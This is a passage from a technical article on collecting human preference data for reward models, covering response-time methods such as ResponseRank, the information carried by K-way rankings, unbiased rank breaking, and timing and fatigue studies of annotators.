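The middle term corrects for answers that took more or less time than expected, so small errors in $\tilde r$ and $\tilde t$ almost cancel out. Halving both errors cuts their effect on the result to about a quarter.

For reward models that are linear in the features of a response, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are included. Adding response times also improved results in their synthetic and semi-synthetic experiments, one of which used preferences between images. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision making, and notes that many old experiments have time stamps from which researchers can recover response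 times.

### ResponseRank

Sawarni and colleagues' formula uses the actual number of seconds, so it needs a correct model of how time depends on the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, needs only the order of the times, and only among similar comparisons:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which times are comparable, such as one annotator's answers on texts of similar length.
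2. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and put an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Have the reward model predict the gap between winner and loser for every comparison.
5. Train it to make the ranking likely under the Plackett-Luce model, with the predicted gaps in place of item qualities.

Suppose an annotator took 20 seconds over one comparison and 50 over another, and the reward model predicts gaps of 1.5 and 0.5. The ranking then has a probability of

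$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1} = 0.39$$

If the reward model had predicted a gap of 0.5 for the quick choice and 1.5 for the slow one, the probability would be 0.19. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. The imaginary comparison at the bottom of the ranking pushes every predicted gap above zero, so winners score higher than losers. In a group with a single comparison, ResponseRank reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

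Kaufmann and colleagues first tried the method on simulated annotators who worked at different speeds, in 100 runs with 50 training comparisons each. The table shows how often the trained model predicted new choices correctly.

| Simulated answers | Choices only | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, one group for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Noisy choices, separately noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
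| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

ResponseRank matched the choice-only model with 61% to 83% of the data. The gain was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, where response times were noisiest. When all annotators were put in one group, using response times gave worse results than using choices alone.

Real response times did not help on MultiPref. ResponseRank with times scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, well below the 52.6% from choices alone and no better than the 47.7% it scored when random numbers replaced the times. For a typical annotator, the correlation between response time and how strongly four annotators agreed on a pair was only −0.08. This was a hard test, because the recorded time also included rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying the answers. The result shows that time stamps in an existing dataset may be useless, but it is weak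 evidence about how times would work for plain choices.

The method itself worked when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by agreement among the four annotators. The score rose to 55.6%, and ResponseRank matched the choice-only model with about 30% fewer pairs. This did not save labour, because four labels on each of 70% of the pairs is about 2.8 times as many labels as one on every pair.

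### When times mislead

Response times make slow, cautious annotators look as if they have weak preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, an annotator who requires twice as much evidence takes four times as long to decide when the options are tied. Grouping responses by annotator removes steady differences like these, but people also speed up with practice and slow down when tired, so a developer may have to group by session as well.

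Long texts cause a similar problem. At four words per second, an extra 100 words add 25 seconds of reading, which can hide any difference in deciding time. In MultiPref, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length. Sorting the comparisons by length as well as by annotator weakened the correlation between time and agreement to −0.05. Hui and Berberich's workers had to click a button before they could answer, which separated reading from answering. But the 1.79 seconds after the click probably excluded most of the deciding, since people can make up their minds while they read.

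Distraction can make a strong preference look weak. If an annotator leaves for lunch in the middle of an obvious comparison, ResponseRank places that comparison last in its group, but the error has no further effect. A developer using a formula based on the actual number of seconds has to remove such records first. Clicking without reading has the opposite effect, because it produces very short times, which are interpreted as strong preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that fast, careless annotators may explain why response times performed especially badly on MultiPref when comparisons were not grouped.

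Annotators who know they are being timed may also change their pace. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research on bargaining in which people could alter their response times to mislead an observer, but they did not test this with annotators. Someone paid per comparison earns more by hurrying through close comparisons, and someone who fears that a project will reject very fast answers may wait before clicking on an easy one. Both habits shrink the difference in response time between easy and hard pairs, and grouping by annotator can't restore it.

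## How much information a ranking of K items carries

A ranking adds information by including more responses in one judgment, whereas grades and response times add information to a choice between two responses. A developer can split a ranking of $K$ responses into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each of which fills one row of a data file. The responses have $K!$ possible orders, so the ranking can carry at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. The number of comparisons it is equivalent to depends on how noise enters the ranking.

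For nine responses, these counts are 36 pairs, 18.5 bits and, under the assumptions below, 12.3 comparisons. A developer who judged the ranking's value by the number of rows would overestimate it almost threefold.

### Counting equivalent comparisons

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so the calculation starts with a single choice. Suppose an annotator picks the best of $r$ responses, and response $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being the pick. The Fisher information about its quality $\lambda_i$, with the other qualities held fixed, is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Adding this up over all the responses gives the total:

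$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the responses are equally good, every $p_i$ is $1/r$ and the total is $1 - 1/r$. That is 1/2 for a pairwise comparison, 2/3 for a choice from three and 3/4 for a choice from four.

To rank $K$ responses, the annotator chooses from all $K$, then from the remaining $K-1$, and so on down to the last two. In the Plackett-Luce model each of these is a new choice with its own noise, so their information adds up:

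$$\sum_{r=2}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1K$$

A single comparison contributes 1/2, so a ranking of K items is worth $2(K - H_K)$ comparisons. For four responses, the choices contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, for a total of 1.92, or 3.8 comparisons.

The table gives the results for several sizes. These are calculations for equally good responses, not measurements of annotators.

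| Responses ranked | Stored pairs | Maximum bits | Equivalent comparisons | Information per response shown (comparison = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 2.7 |

The six pairs from a four-way ranking are worth only 3.8 comparisons because they share their errors.

The maximum in bits is too high for a different reason: it leaves out noise. Take the three responses from the earlier worked example, with qualities 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the developer knows these values but not which response has which. A ranking of the three then carries 0.62 bits about the true order, out of a possible 2.6. A comparison of two responses picked at random carries 0.26 bits, so the ranking is worth about 2.3 comparisons by this measure too.

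A four-way ranking yields more information per hour than pairwise comparisons if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one comparison. If a comparison takes one minute, the ranking has to take less than 3 minutes 50 seconds.

The last column of the table matters when reading takes up most of the time. An annotator who makes 3.8 comparisons reads 7.7 responses, nearly twice as many as for one ranking of four. With long technical answers, ranking could therefore almost double the information per hour, if ordering the four answers takes little time once the annotator has read them.

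### The same count as a limit on error

The quantity $K - H_K$ also appears in a limit on how accurate estimates from rankings can be. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, considered $N$ rankings of $K$ items each, taken from a pool of $n$ items. They used the Cramér-Rao bound, a general result that limits the precision of any unbiased estimate by the Fisher information in the data. Under the Plackett-Luce model, no unbiased method can guarantee a total squared error below

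$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{N\,(K - H_K)}$$

For a pairwise comparison, $K = 2$ and $K - H_K = 1/2$. To get the same bound as with rankings of $K$ items, a developer needs $2(K - H_K)$ comparisons for every ranking, as in the table.

Hajek and colleagues used simulations to test whether a real method can come close to the lower bound on error. They simulated between 16 and 128 complete rankings of 1,024 items and split each ranking into random sets of equal size, from very large sets down to pairs, so every item appeared equally often whatever the set size. The error of the usual estimate, maximum likelihood, approached the bound as the number of rankings grew.

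When all items were equally good, the error was about four times as large with pairs as with the largest sets. This agrees with the calculation, in which the information per response shown rises from 1 for a pair towards a ceiling of 4 as sets get larger. When qualities ranged from −2 to 2, so that the best item beat the worst 98% of the time, the error was about six times as large with pairs.

So rankings have a larger advantage when items differ in quality. The worked example has the same pattern on a smaller scale. With qualities of 2, 1 and 0, the total Fisher information in a ranking is 0.84, down from 1.17 for three equal responses. The information in an average comparison falls proportionally further, from 0.50 to 0.33, because a random pair sometimes has an obvious winner. The ranking is then worth 2.5 average comparisons instead of 2.3. But a developer who could compare only neighbours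 in quality would need just 2.1 comparisons to match the ranking.

### Naming the best, or the best and the worst

A best-of-$K$ choice is only the first stage of a ranking. For equally good responses its information is $1 - 1/K$, so it is worth

$$2\left(1 - \frac1K\right)$$

comparisons. That is 1.5 for four responses and 1.8 for nine, and it never exceeds 2 however many responses the annotator reads. As the set grows, each response wins less often, and a single win gives no information about the order of the losers.

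Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 best-of-four choices for their writing-style tasks. By this calculation, the choices carried as much information as about 7,500 comparisons, although pairing each winner with its three losers would give 15,000 pairs. Full rankings of the same sets would have carried as much as about 19,000 comparisons. The annotators had already read all four texts, so ranking them would have added only the time needed to put the other three in order.

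A ranking that stops partway carries an intermediate amount of information. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, derived a Cramér-Rao bound for annotators who list only their top $m$ of $K$ items in order. The earlier calculation still applies, but it counts only the first $m$ choices.

| Answer about four equally good responses | Stored pairs | Equivalent comparisons |
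|---|---|---|
| The best | 3 | 1.5 |
| The best and the second best, in order | 5 | 2.8 |
| The best and the worst | 5 | about 2.8 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 3.8 |

The figure of 2.8 for best and worst is less certain than the others. It assumes that after naming the best response, the annotator makes a separate choice of the worst from the remaining three, and that this choice carries as much information as choosing the best of three. If the answer instead gives the two ends of a Plackett-Luce ranking, the figure is 3.6, nearly as high as for a full ranking. The double-exponential noise in that model has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so a mediocre response can easily come first by luck, but a good one rarely comes last. Whether annotators' mistakes have this asymmetry needs to be tested, so 2.8 is the more cautious figure for planning.

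### Larger sets when the goal is to find the best item

A developer may only want to find a good item, such as the best of several candidate models, rather than estimate the quality of every item. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied a program that repeatedly picks $K$ of $n$ items to show and receives a noisy answer each time. With an error probability of at most $\delta$, the program must name a near-best item, meaning one that would beat the true best with a probability above $1/2 - \epsilon$.

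If each answer names only the winner, the number of answers needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

This formula does not contain $K$, so sets of fifty items are no better than pairs, apart from constant factors. Such results ignore constant factors, so the gain of up to twofold from the best-of-$K$ formula would not show up here. If each answer ranks the top $m$ items, the bound falls by a factor of $m$. Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of both bounds.

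They attribute the lack of any gain to two effects that cancel out. A larger set tests more items at once, but a good item has more competitors and is less likely to win. They also estimate roughly that naming a winner gives about $\ln K$ nats of information, which grows slowly with $K$, while ranking the top $m$ gives about $m$ times as much. The Fisher calculation gives a firmer reason, which is that the information a winner provides about quality hardly grows with $K$.

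The pattern is the same when the goal is to rank all the items. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) counted a ranking as correct if it reversed only pairs of nearly equal strength. They found that the number of winner-only answers needed is on the order of $(n/\epsilon^2)\ln(n/\delta)$, which again does not depend on $K$, and that using top-$m$ rankings reduces this number by a factor of $m$. For this goal they proved matching upper and lower bounds, though the lower bound for rankings covers only algorithms that treat all items alike.

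These are worst-case results, and the worst case is a set of nearly equal items. The proof for finding the best item uses one item that is slightly stronger than all the others, which are identical. Larger sets can help a great deal when one item is far ahead, as Saha and Gopalan (2019) showed in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*. With strengths scaled so that the best item has strength 1, their bound on the number of winner-only answers contains the factor

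$$\frac{\text{sum of the } K \text{ largest strengths}}{K}$$

With sets of ten, if every item except the best has a strength of 0.99, the factor is 0.99 and large sets save almost nothing. If the others have a strength of 0.01, the factor is 0.11, close to the maximum tenfold saving. The best item then wins nearly every time it appears, and each win is evidence against nine other items at once.

Fisher information is consistent with this. If one of four responses beats each of the others 95% of the time, a best-of-four choice carries as much information as 2.6 comparisons between that response and one of the others, up from 1.5 when all four are equally good. But both kinds of judgment carry little information in absolute terms here, because the answer is so predictable.

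### When rank breaking gives the right answer

The main concern with rank breaking is whether a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the resulting pairs is consistent, meaning its estimates approach the items' true qualities as the number of rankings grows.

Splitting complete rankings into all their pairs doesn't bias the estimates if annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, even though the pairs are correlated. Under this model, the probability of ranking $i$ above $j$ is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, whatever else is in the set, so each pair has the right probability on its own. In the worked example, the three orders that put A above B have probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.07. These add up to 0.73 before rounding, the same as for a direct comparison of A with B.

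The correlation does make the estimates look more certain than they are. Software that treats the 36 pairs from a nine-way ranking as independent will report standard errors about 1.8 times too small, assuming near-equal responses. For four-way rankings they will be about 1.3 times too small. (A reward model can also overfit when many of its training pairs come from the same prompt, which is a separate problem.)

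Hajek and colleagues describe how to get independent pairs from a ranking. The developer randomly divides the items into pairs that share no items, such as A with C and B with D, and reads off the order within each pair. This is wasteful for small sets, since it extracts two comparisons from a four-way ranking worth 3.8 comparisons, and four from a nine-way ranking worth 12.3.

Developers can also safely split winner-only answers into pairs. If A wins against B and C, the developer can store "A over B" and "A over C". Among all the choices won by A or B, A's share approaches the probability that A would beat B in a direct comparison.

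### When rank breaking is biased

Selecting pairs by their position in the ranking biases the estimates of quality. For example, a developer might keep only the top and bottom responses from each ranking to get clear pairs. If responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, A ranks first and C last with probability 0.486, and C ranks first and A last with probability 0.024. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs puts A 3 units above C instead of 2. It also puts A 1.8 units above B and B 1.2 units above C, although the true gaps are equal. Collecting more rankings would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

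The error arises because the selection favours rankings in which the two responses are far apart. By keeping only first and last places, the developer drops the rankings in which A and C are neighbours, and C has the best chance of finishing above A in those rankings.

Building on work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, Khetan and Oh describe which pairs can be stored without biasing the estimates. They look for separators, items that divide the rest of the set into those ranked above and those ranked below. For each separator, the developer may store the pairs that place it above each lower-ranked item, and must give all those pairs the same weight. Any other pair can introduce bias.

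In a complete ranking, every item except the last is a separator, so all the pairs are safe to store, but a partial answer can imply pairs that are not. Suppose an annotator names A as the best of four items and D as the worst but doesn't order B and C. This answer implies five pairs. If it gives the two ends of a Plackett-Luce ranking, only the three pairs that A wins are safe to store. B over D and C over D are also true, but adding them would distort the scale. A developer who wants to use the choice of worst needs a model that includes it explicitly.

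Khetan and Oh simulated 1,024 items, with annotators who each saw 128 at a time and gave partial orders with eight separators at random positions. The squared error fell in proportion to the number of answers when they used the safe pairs, but the estimates were inconsistent when they used the same number of pairs chosen at random. At small sample sizes, a biased method can still have the lower error because its estimates vary less, so a developer with little data may not notice the bias.

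### What splitting loses

Even when rank breaking is unbiased, it can waste some of the information in a ranking. The alternative is to train on the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking, known as the full likelihood. For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true reward, and that with enough data the full likelihood has the smaller variance.

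In their simulation, each response had three random features, and the number of rankings went from 10 to 500. The full likelihood had the lower error as the data grew, and its lead was larger for nine responses than for four. They show the size of the lead only in a graph, but for equally good responses it can be calculated:

| Responses ranked | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth after splitting into equally weighted pairs | Loss |
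|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 comparisons | 2.3 comparisons | 4% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 8% |
| 9 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 12% |

The loss approaches 25% for very large sets but is modest at the sizes developers use. A developer with four-way rankings could make up for it by collecting about 6% more rankings.

Better weights can remove nearly all of the loss. Khetan and Oh weight each pair by one divided by the number of items ranked below the winner. In the ranking A, B, C, D, the three pairs that A wins each get a weight of 1/3, the two that B wins each get 1/2, and C over D gets 1. Each stage of the ranking then has the same total weight, as in the full likelihood. In simulations where annotators listed their top items in order, these weights gave the same error as the full likelihood, and equal weights gave a higher error.

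Weights matter much more when the sets differ in size. In another simulation, 1,024 people listed their top eight of 128 items and 81,920 people made a single pairwise comparison. Each list splits into 988 pairs, so the lists supplied about a million pairs, far outnumbering the single comparisons. Weighting all pairs equally gave roughly ten times the error of the recommended weights. The imbalance is milder for reward models. A nine-way ranking produces six times as many pairs as a four-way ranking but carries only 3.2 times as much information. For near-equal responses, the best weight for a pair from the nine-way ranking is half that for a pair from the four-way one.

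The full likelihood of a complete ranking is a short product that is easy to compute, so there is no need to split the ranking into pairs for speed. The likelihood of a partial answer can be harder to compute. If an annotator says only which item came tenth, the full likelihood requires a sum over all $9!$ orders of the nine items above it, or 362,880 terms. Rank breaking avoids this sum, but Khetan and Oh calculate that it could increase the squared error by a factor of about the item's position, here ten, ignoring logarithmic factors.

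On rankings from real people, the choice of method made little difference. Khetan and Oh used 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi and measured how well each method's overall order agreed with the individual rankings. The full-likelihood method and their weighted-pairs method both had an average Kendall correlation of 0.309, and averaging each item's rank gave 0.315.

When the methods could use only each person's top five, the correlation fell to 0.217 for the full likelihood and 0.200 for weighted pairs, but only to 0.295 for average ranks. If the Plackett-Luce model were correct, the top fives from so many people should give nearly the same order as their complete rankings. The drop suggests that people don't choose their favourites and order the rest in quite the way the model describes. Khetan and Oh point out that none of these methods is designed to maximise this correlation,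 so the test is imperfect.

### The assumption of constant noise

Every count of equivalent comparisons in this section assumes that noise does not grow with $K$, so that an annotator perceives each of nine responses as precisely as each of two. The counts are sensitive to this assumption because Fisher information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise. If the noise is 40% greater in a four-way ranking than in a comparison, the ranking is worth 2.0 comparisons instead of 3.8. If the noise is 80% greater in a nine-way ranking than in a four-way one, the five extra responses add no information.

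The model also assumes that annotators order the bottom of a ranking as carefully as the top. In a nine-way ranking, 44% of the information comes from the order of the last five responses. An annotator who picks out the best four and orders the rest at random supplies none of that 44%, but the data file still includes ten pairs from those five responses.

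## How time and reliability change as K grows

Whether a large ranking is worth the time depends on how quickly people can make it and how noisy their answers become. Researchers have measured the time more directly than the noise.

### Ranking hotels

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed Mechanical Turk workers as they ranked New York hotels by dragging them into order. The workers saw only four facts about each unnamed hotel: its average guest rating, its price per night, and the travel times to Times Square and to the nearest airport.

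In one experiment, 202 workers each ranked nine sets, which ranged from two to ten hotels. In the other, 206 workers saw ten hotels at a time and had to order only the top $k$, above a green bar on the screen. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average times in each experiment. In seconds, with $l$ for the number of hotels in a full ranking:

$$t_{\text{full}} = 5.33\,l, \qquad t_{\text{top-}k} = 32.25 + 1.38\,k$$

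By these formulas, ordering two hotels took 10.7 seconds and ordering ten took 53. Naming only the best of ten took 34 seconds, and each further place in the ranking added 1.4 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra places took little time because a worker reads all ten descriptions and forms preferences before picking out the top $k$. Reading and forming preferences take the same time whatever $k$ is, and they take far longer than picking.

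The table combines the second formula with the count of equivalent comparisons, for equally good items and constant noise.

| Places ordered, out of ten | Time | Equivalent comparisons | Equivalent comparisons per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 s | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 36 s | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 39 s | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| All | 45 s | 14.1 | 19.0 |

Pairwise comparisons take 10.7 seconds each, or 5.6 per minute. Naming the best of ten hotels yields less information per minute than comparing pairs, while ranking all ten yields much more. The worker reads ten descriptions whether choosing or ranking, but a full ranking gives nearly eight times as much information as a single choice and takes only a third longer.

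The first formula gives a lower estimate of the advantage of full rankings. A ranking of ten hotels took five times as long as a ranking of two and carried 14.1 times as much information, so it yielded 2.8 times as much information per second. The table implies 3.4 times as much. The two experiments used different workers and hotels, and their formulas differ by about nine seconds in the time they give for ranking ten hotels.

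Zhao and colleagues chose straight lines for simplicity, although earlier work on the cost of experiments had argued for quadratic curves. The ratio of 2.8 compares the two ends of the line, where a straight fit is least accurate if the true relation is curved. If ordering two hotels really took 8 seconds instead of 10.7, the ratio would fall to 2.1.

A second study also found that asking for more of the order added little time. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) gave 432 workers sets of five countries, films or paintings to judge by population, box-office earnings or auction price. Depending on the format, workers gave the top item, the top two or three in no particular order, or a full ranking. The average time per question was similar in eight of the nine formats. It was longer in the ninth, where workers picked three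 items and then ranked the answers they expected from other people. Most of the other formats also included such a prediction, which may have hidden small differences in how long workers took to give their own answers.

Zhao and colleagues measured only times, so workers may have ordered the last places badly without the study detecting it. Moving a hotel with the mouse takes about a second, so 1.4 seconds per place leaves little time for thought. Because the hotels started in a random order, a worker who dragged a few favourites to the top and left the rest alone would have submitted a complete ranking with a random lower half.

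### Adding one item at a time

Rankings had a much smaller advantage in a study of job offers. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, described each offer by its salary, days working from home and length of probation. Fifty workers read about an invented person's tastes and judged the offers on that person's behalf. They had one minute for each format and answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions.

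In the ranking format, workers first put two offers in order, then inserted one new offer into the sorted list with each later question. In the pairwise format, the winner of the last comparison stayed on the screen and was compared with a new offer. Both formats introduced one new offer per question, but a pairwise question took 4 seconds and an insertion took 6 to 7.5 seconds.

After 8 to 10 ranking questions, a worker had a sorted list of 9 to 11 offers. With constant noise, such a list is worth between 12 and 16 equivalent comparisons. The pairwise format produced 15 comparisons in the same minute, so the two formats yielded about the same amount of information. (The winner that stays on the screen is likely to be better than the newcomer, so the 15 comparisons are probably worth slightly less than 15 between equals.)

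Sorting about ten job offers took a minute, close to the 53 seconds for ten hotels, but each pairwise comparison took 4 seconds for job offers and 10.7 for hotels. The job comparisons were faster because workers had only one new offer to read each time, which also made comparisons of web pages quick for Carterette and colleagues' assessors. Ranking saves the most time over pairwise comparison when each comparison would require reading two new items.

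Workers found about equally good job offers in every format. When Zintgraf and colleagues simulated the workers, ranking found better offers than pairwise comparison, especially with noisy answers. The simulated workers judged every item with the same noise, however long the list was. Real people's noise may change as the list grows, which would be one reason for the difference, but an experiment with 50 workers who had a minute each is too small to confirm this.

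### Noisier lower places

Economists and marketing researchers have studied the reliability of lower places since the early 1980s. They usually use the rank-ordered logit, a Plackett-Luce model that calculates each item's quality from its characteristics. For hotels, these would be the price, the rating and the two travel times, each with a coefficient that measures how much people care about it. Marketing researchers developed the same model independently, as *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* recounts, and called it the exploded logit because each ranking "explodes" into a series of choices.

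This structure lets a researcher check the model by estimating the coefficients from first places alone, then from the first two places, then from the first three, and so on. If the model is right, the estimates should differ only by chance and become more precise as more places are included.

Estimates from rankings often change with the number of places used. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this problem to a 1982 paper by Chapman and Staelin. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the coefficients often shrank towards zero with each lower place. In a logit model, the size of a coefficient is relative to the noise, so people who choose more randomly produce smaller coefficients. The usual conclusion was that people know what they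 like best but are less certain about the lower places.

Researchers have adapted the model to allow for this. The version that Nair, Bhat and colleagues describe in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* gives each place $j$ its own scale $\mu_j$, with $\mu_1 = 1$:

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \cdots \succ i_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\mu_j \lambda_{i_j}}}{\sum_{m=j}^{K} e^{\mu_j \lambda_{i_m}}}$$

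If every $\mu_j$ is 1, this is the Plackett-Luce model. A scale of 0.5 means the noise at that place is twice as large as at the top, and a scale of zero means people choose at random. For nearly equal items, the Fisher information from each place is multiplied by $\mu_j^2$.

If the scale falls by 10% with each place, and people choose the top item with no more noise than in a pairwise comparison, a ranking of ten items is worth 7.5 comparisons rather than 14.1. At the speeds of the first hotel experiment, it would yield 1.5 times as much information per second as pairwise comparisons, rather than 2.8 times.

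It can still be worth asking annotators to rank the lower places, even when those rankings are noisy. Ordering the last two of ten hotels takes only 1.4 seconds and, if noise is constant, adds as much information as one pairwise comparison. Comparing a fresh pair takes 10.7 seconds, nearly eight times as long. A fresh pair would be the better use of time only if the noise at the last place were more than 2.8 times as large as in a fresh comparison.

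The greater danger is treating noisy rank positions as precise. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that complete rankings can cause substantial bias when some respondents can't rank every item. Suppose responses A, B and C have qualities 2, 1 and 0, and half the annotators make their first choice as carefully as the rest but order the other two at random. When A comes first, the careful annotators put B above C 73% of the time and the others 50%, which averages 62%. A model fitted to those second choices would estimate the gap between B and C at about 0.47 instead of 1, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not correct the error.

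Researchers can avoid the bias by discarding the lower places. Van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007), in a working paper of the same title, noted that researchers usually used only part of a reported ranking. But this also discards good information from people who can rank everything. Fok and colleagues' model instead sorts respondents into groups with different ranking abilities, which it estimates from the rankings. Its estimates are more precise than those from first places alone whenever some people can rank more than one item.

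A reward model could use the same idea, or learn a scale for each place in the ranking during training. The developer would need to store each ranking whole, because separate rows of chosen and rejected responses don't record each response's place.

### Shrinking coefficients without careless people

Yan and Yoo show that the coefficients can shrink even if people rank every place equally well. The rank-ordered logit assumes double-exponential noise. With any other noise, the choice of second place depends on which item came first in a way the model ignores, and this dependence can look like growing uncertainty.

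In their example, people rank three items with qualities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each person forms one noisy impression of each item and orders the items by those impressions without further error. The noise is normal, with the same variance as the logit model assumes. The three items come first with these probabilities:

| Item | True quality | Chance of first place | Quality estimated from first places | Quality estimated from full rankings |
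|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 68.6% | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 24.7% | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.7% | 0 | 0 |

Adding the second place shrinks the estimates by 15% and 27%, even though the annotators are just as careful as before. With uniform noise, the estimates shrink by 17% and 31%.

Items 2 and 3 show the cause. Item 2 comes first 3.7 times as often as item 3, which implies a gap of 1.30 in a logit model. Item 1 comes first with item 2 ahead of item 3 in 48.3% of all rankings, and with item 3 ahead of item 2 in 20.3%. That ratio is only 2.4, which implies a gap of 0.87. A normal distribution has a thinner upper tail than the double-exponential one, so a weak item rarely comes first by luck. First choices therefore separate the items more than the logit model predicts, and second choices separate them less.

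This is a serious objection to the older evidence. The earlier sections treated the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models as nearly interchangeable, which is reasonable for pairs, but for rankings the choice between them can make the lower places look less reliable than they are. Nair and colleagues favour the rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal noise, and argue that the shrinkage comes from the logit model rather than from the difficulty of ranking. Few researchers had used the probit model because its probabilities used to be hard to compute.

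Even if the objection is right, people may still rank the lower places poorly. Misfit and carelessness can both shrink the coefficients, and they are hard to tell apart using rankings from one occasion. Misfit alone may also do only modest practical damage. In Yan and Yoo's example, a logit model fitted to full rankings gives the worst item a 9.3% chance of coming first instead of 6.7%, but still orders the items correctly.

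First choices seem fairly reliable in either case. Experiments by Caparrós and colleagues in 2008 suggested that the top choices in rankings give similar results to questions that ask only for the favourite. The researchers attributed much of the earlier disagreement between the two formats to differences in experimental design.

### Memory within one ranking

A large set can also make every position in the ranking noisier, including the first, if people lose track of what they have read. The hotel study provides little evidence of this, because four numbers per hotel fit on one screen and workers could recheck any of them in a second. Chatbot responses take much longer to reread. An annotator who has forgotten the second of nine responses can spend time rereading it or rely on a vague impression, which adds noise.

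Reading an average comparison of short chatbot replies in the helpfulness data takes 89 seconds, and reading four responses of the same length would take 157 seconds, including the prompt. If noise is constant, a four-way ranking yields as much information as 3.8 comparisons, so the annotator could spend another three minutes rereading and ordering before pairs yielded more per hour. If the annotator needed no extra time, the noise in each impression could be 47% higher before pairs yielded more per hour.

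Two studies of texts hint at such an effect, but neither isolated the role of memory. Zouhar and colleagues' translators took longer per version once they had four to score, and Gooding and colleagues' annotators agreed less when they had to rank several summaries.

Before their main study, Hosseini and colleagues tried sets of four to six items. Larger sets generally produced a more accurate overall order, but the researchers chose five to limit mental effort. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that noise stayed constant, because a question about six items can carry more information than one about four even if people judge each item less precisely.

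For years, the organisers of WMT, an annual contest between machine-translation systems, had annotators rank five translations of a sentence at a time. Agreement between annotators was low, and a ranking did not show whether even the best of the five was good. In 2017 the organisers made ratings of single translations on a 100-point scale their official method. This changed both the number of translations per judgment and the kind of judgment, from relative to absolute, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from comparing five translations at once.

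### Tiredness over a session

People also tire, whichever format they use. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed ten adults with paralysis videos of an assistive robot and asked how fast it should move in a kitchen, how far it should stay from them and how often it should notify them. Each participant used three methods in a random order.

The full set of pairwise questions contained 153 comparisons. Shankar and colleagues stopped the participants after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when they had completed an average of 41. At that rate, 44 seconds per comparison, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire about the same preferences took 4 minutes 10 seconds. Describing them in speech or writing took 6 minutes 16 seconds, and participants rated this as less demanding than the comparisons on every part of a standard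 workload scale.

One participant went straight from the comparisons to the spoken or written descriptions and gave unusually high scores for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues think tiredness carried over. They did not test whether answers became less consistent towards the end, so the study is evidence that long sessions of comparisons are a burden, but not that they make judgments noisier. The participants had severe motor impairments, and an office worker might find the same session much easier. The study also didn't include rankings. Ranking several videos would have required fewer answers, but participants would have had to remember more for each one.

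Practice has the opposite effect. Zintgraf and colleagues tested their system with two traffic experts in Amsterdam, who chose between traffic light settings using 11 measures. The first expert started with comparisons, taking 11 seconds for each, and then took 13 seconds for each ranking question. The second started with rankings, taking 31 seconds for each, and then took only 8 seconds per comparison. Both spent more time in total on whichever format came first. Testing all the pairs in the morning and all the rankings in the afternoon would therefore mix the effect of format with the effects of practice and tiredness.

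### Measuring the noise on chatbot responses

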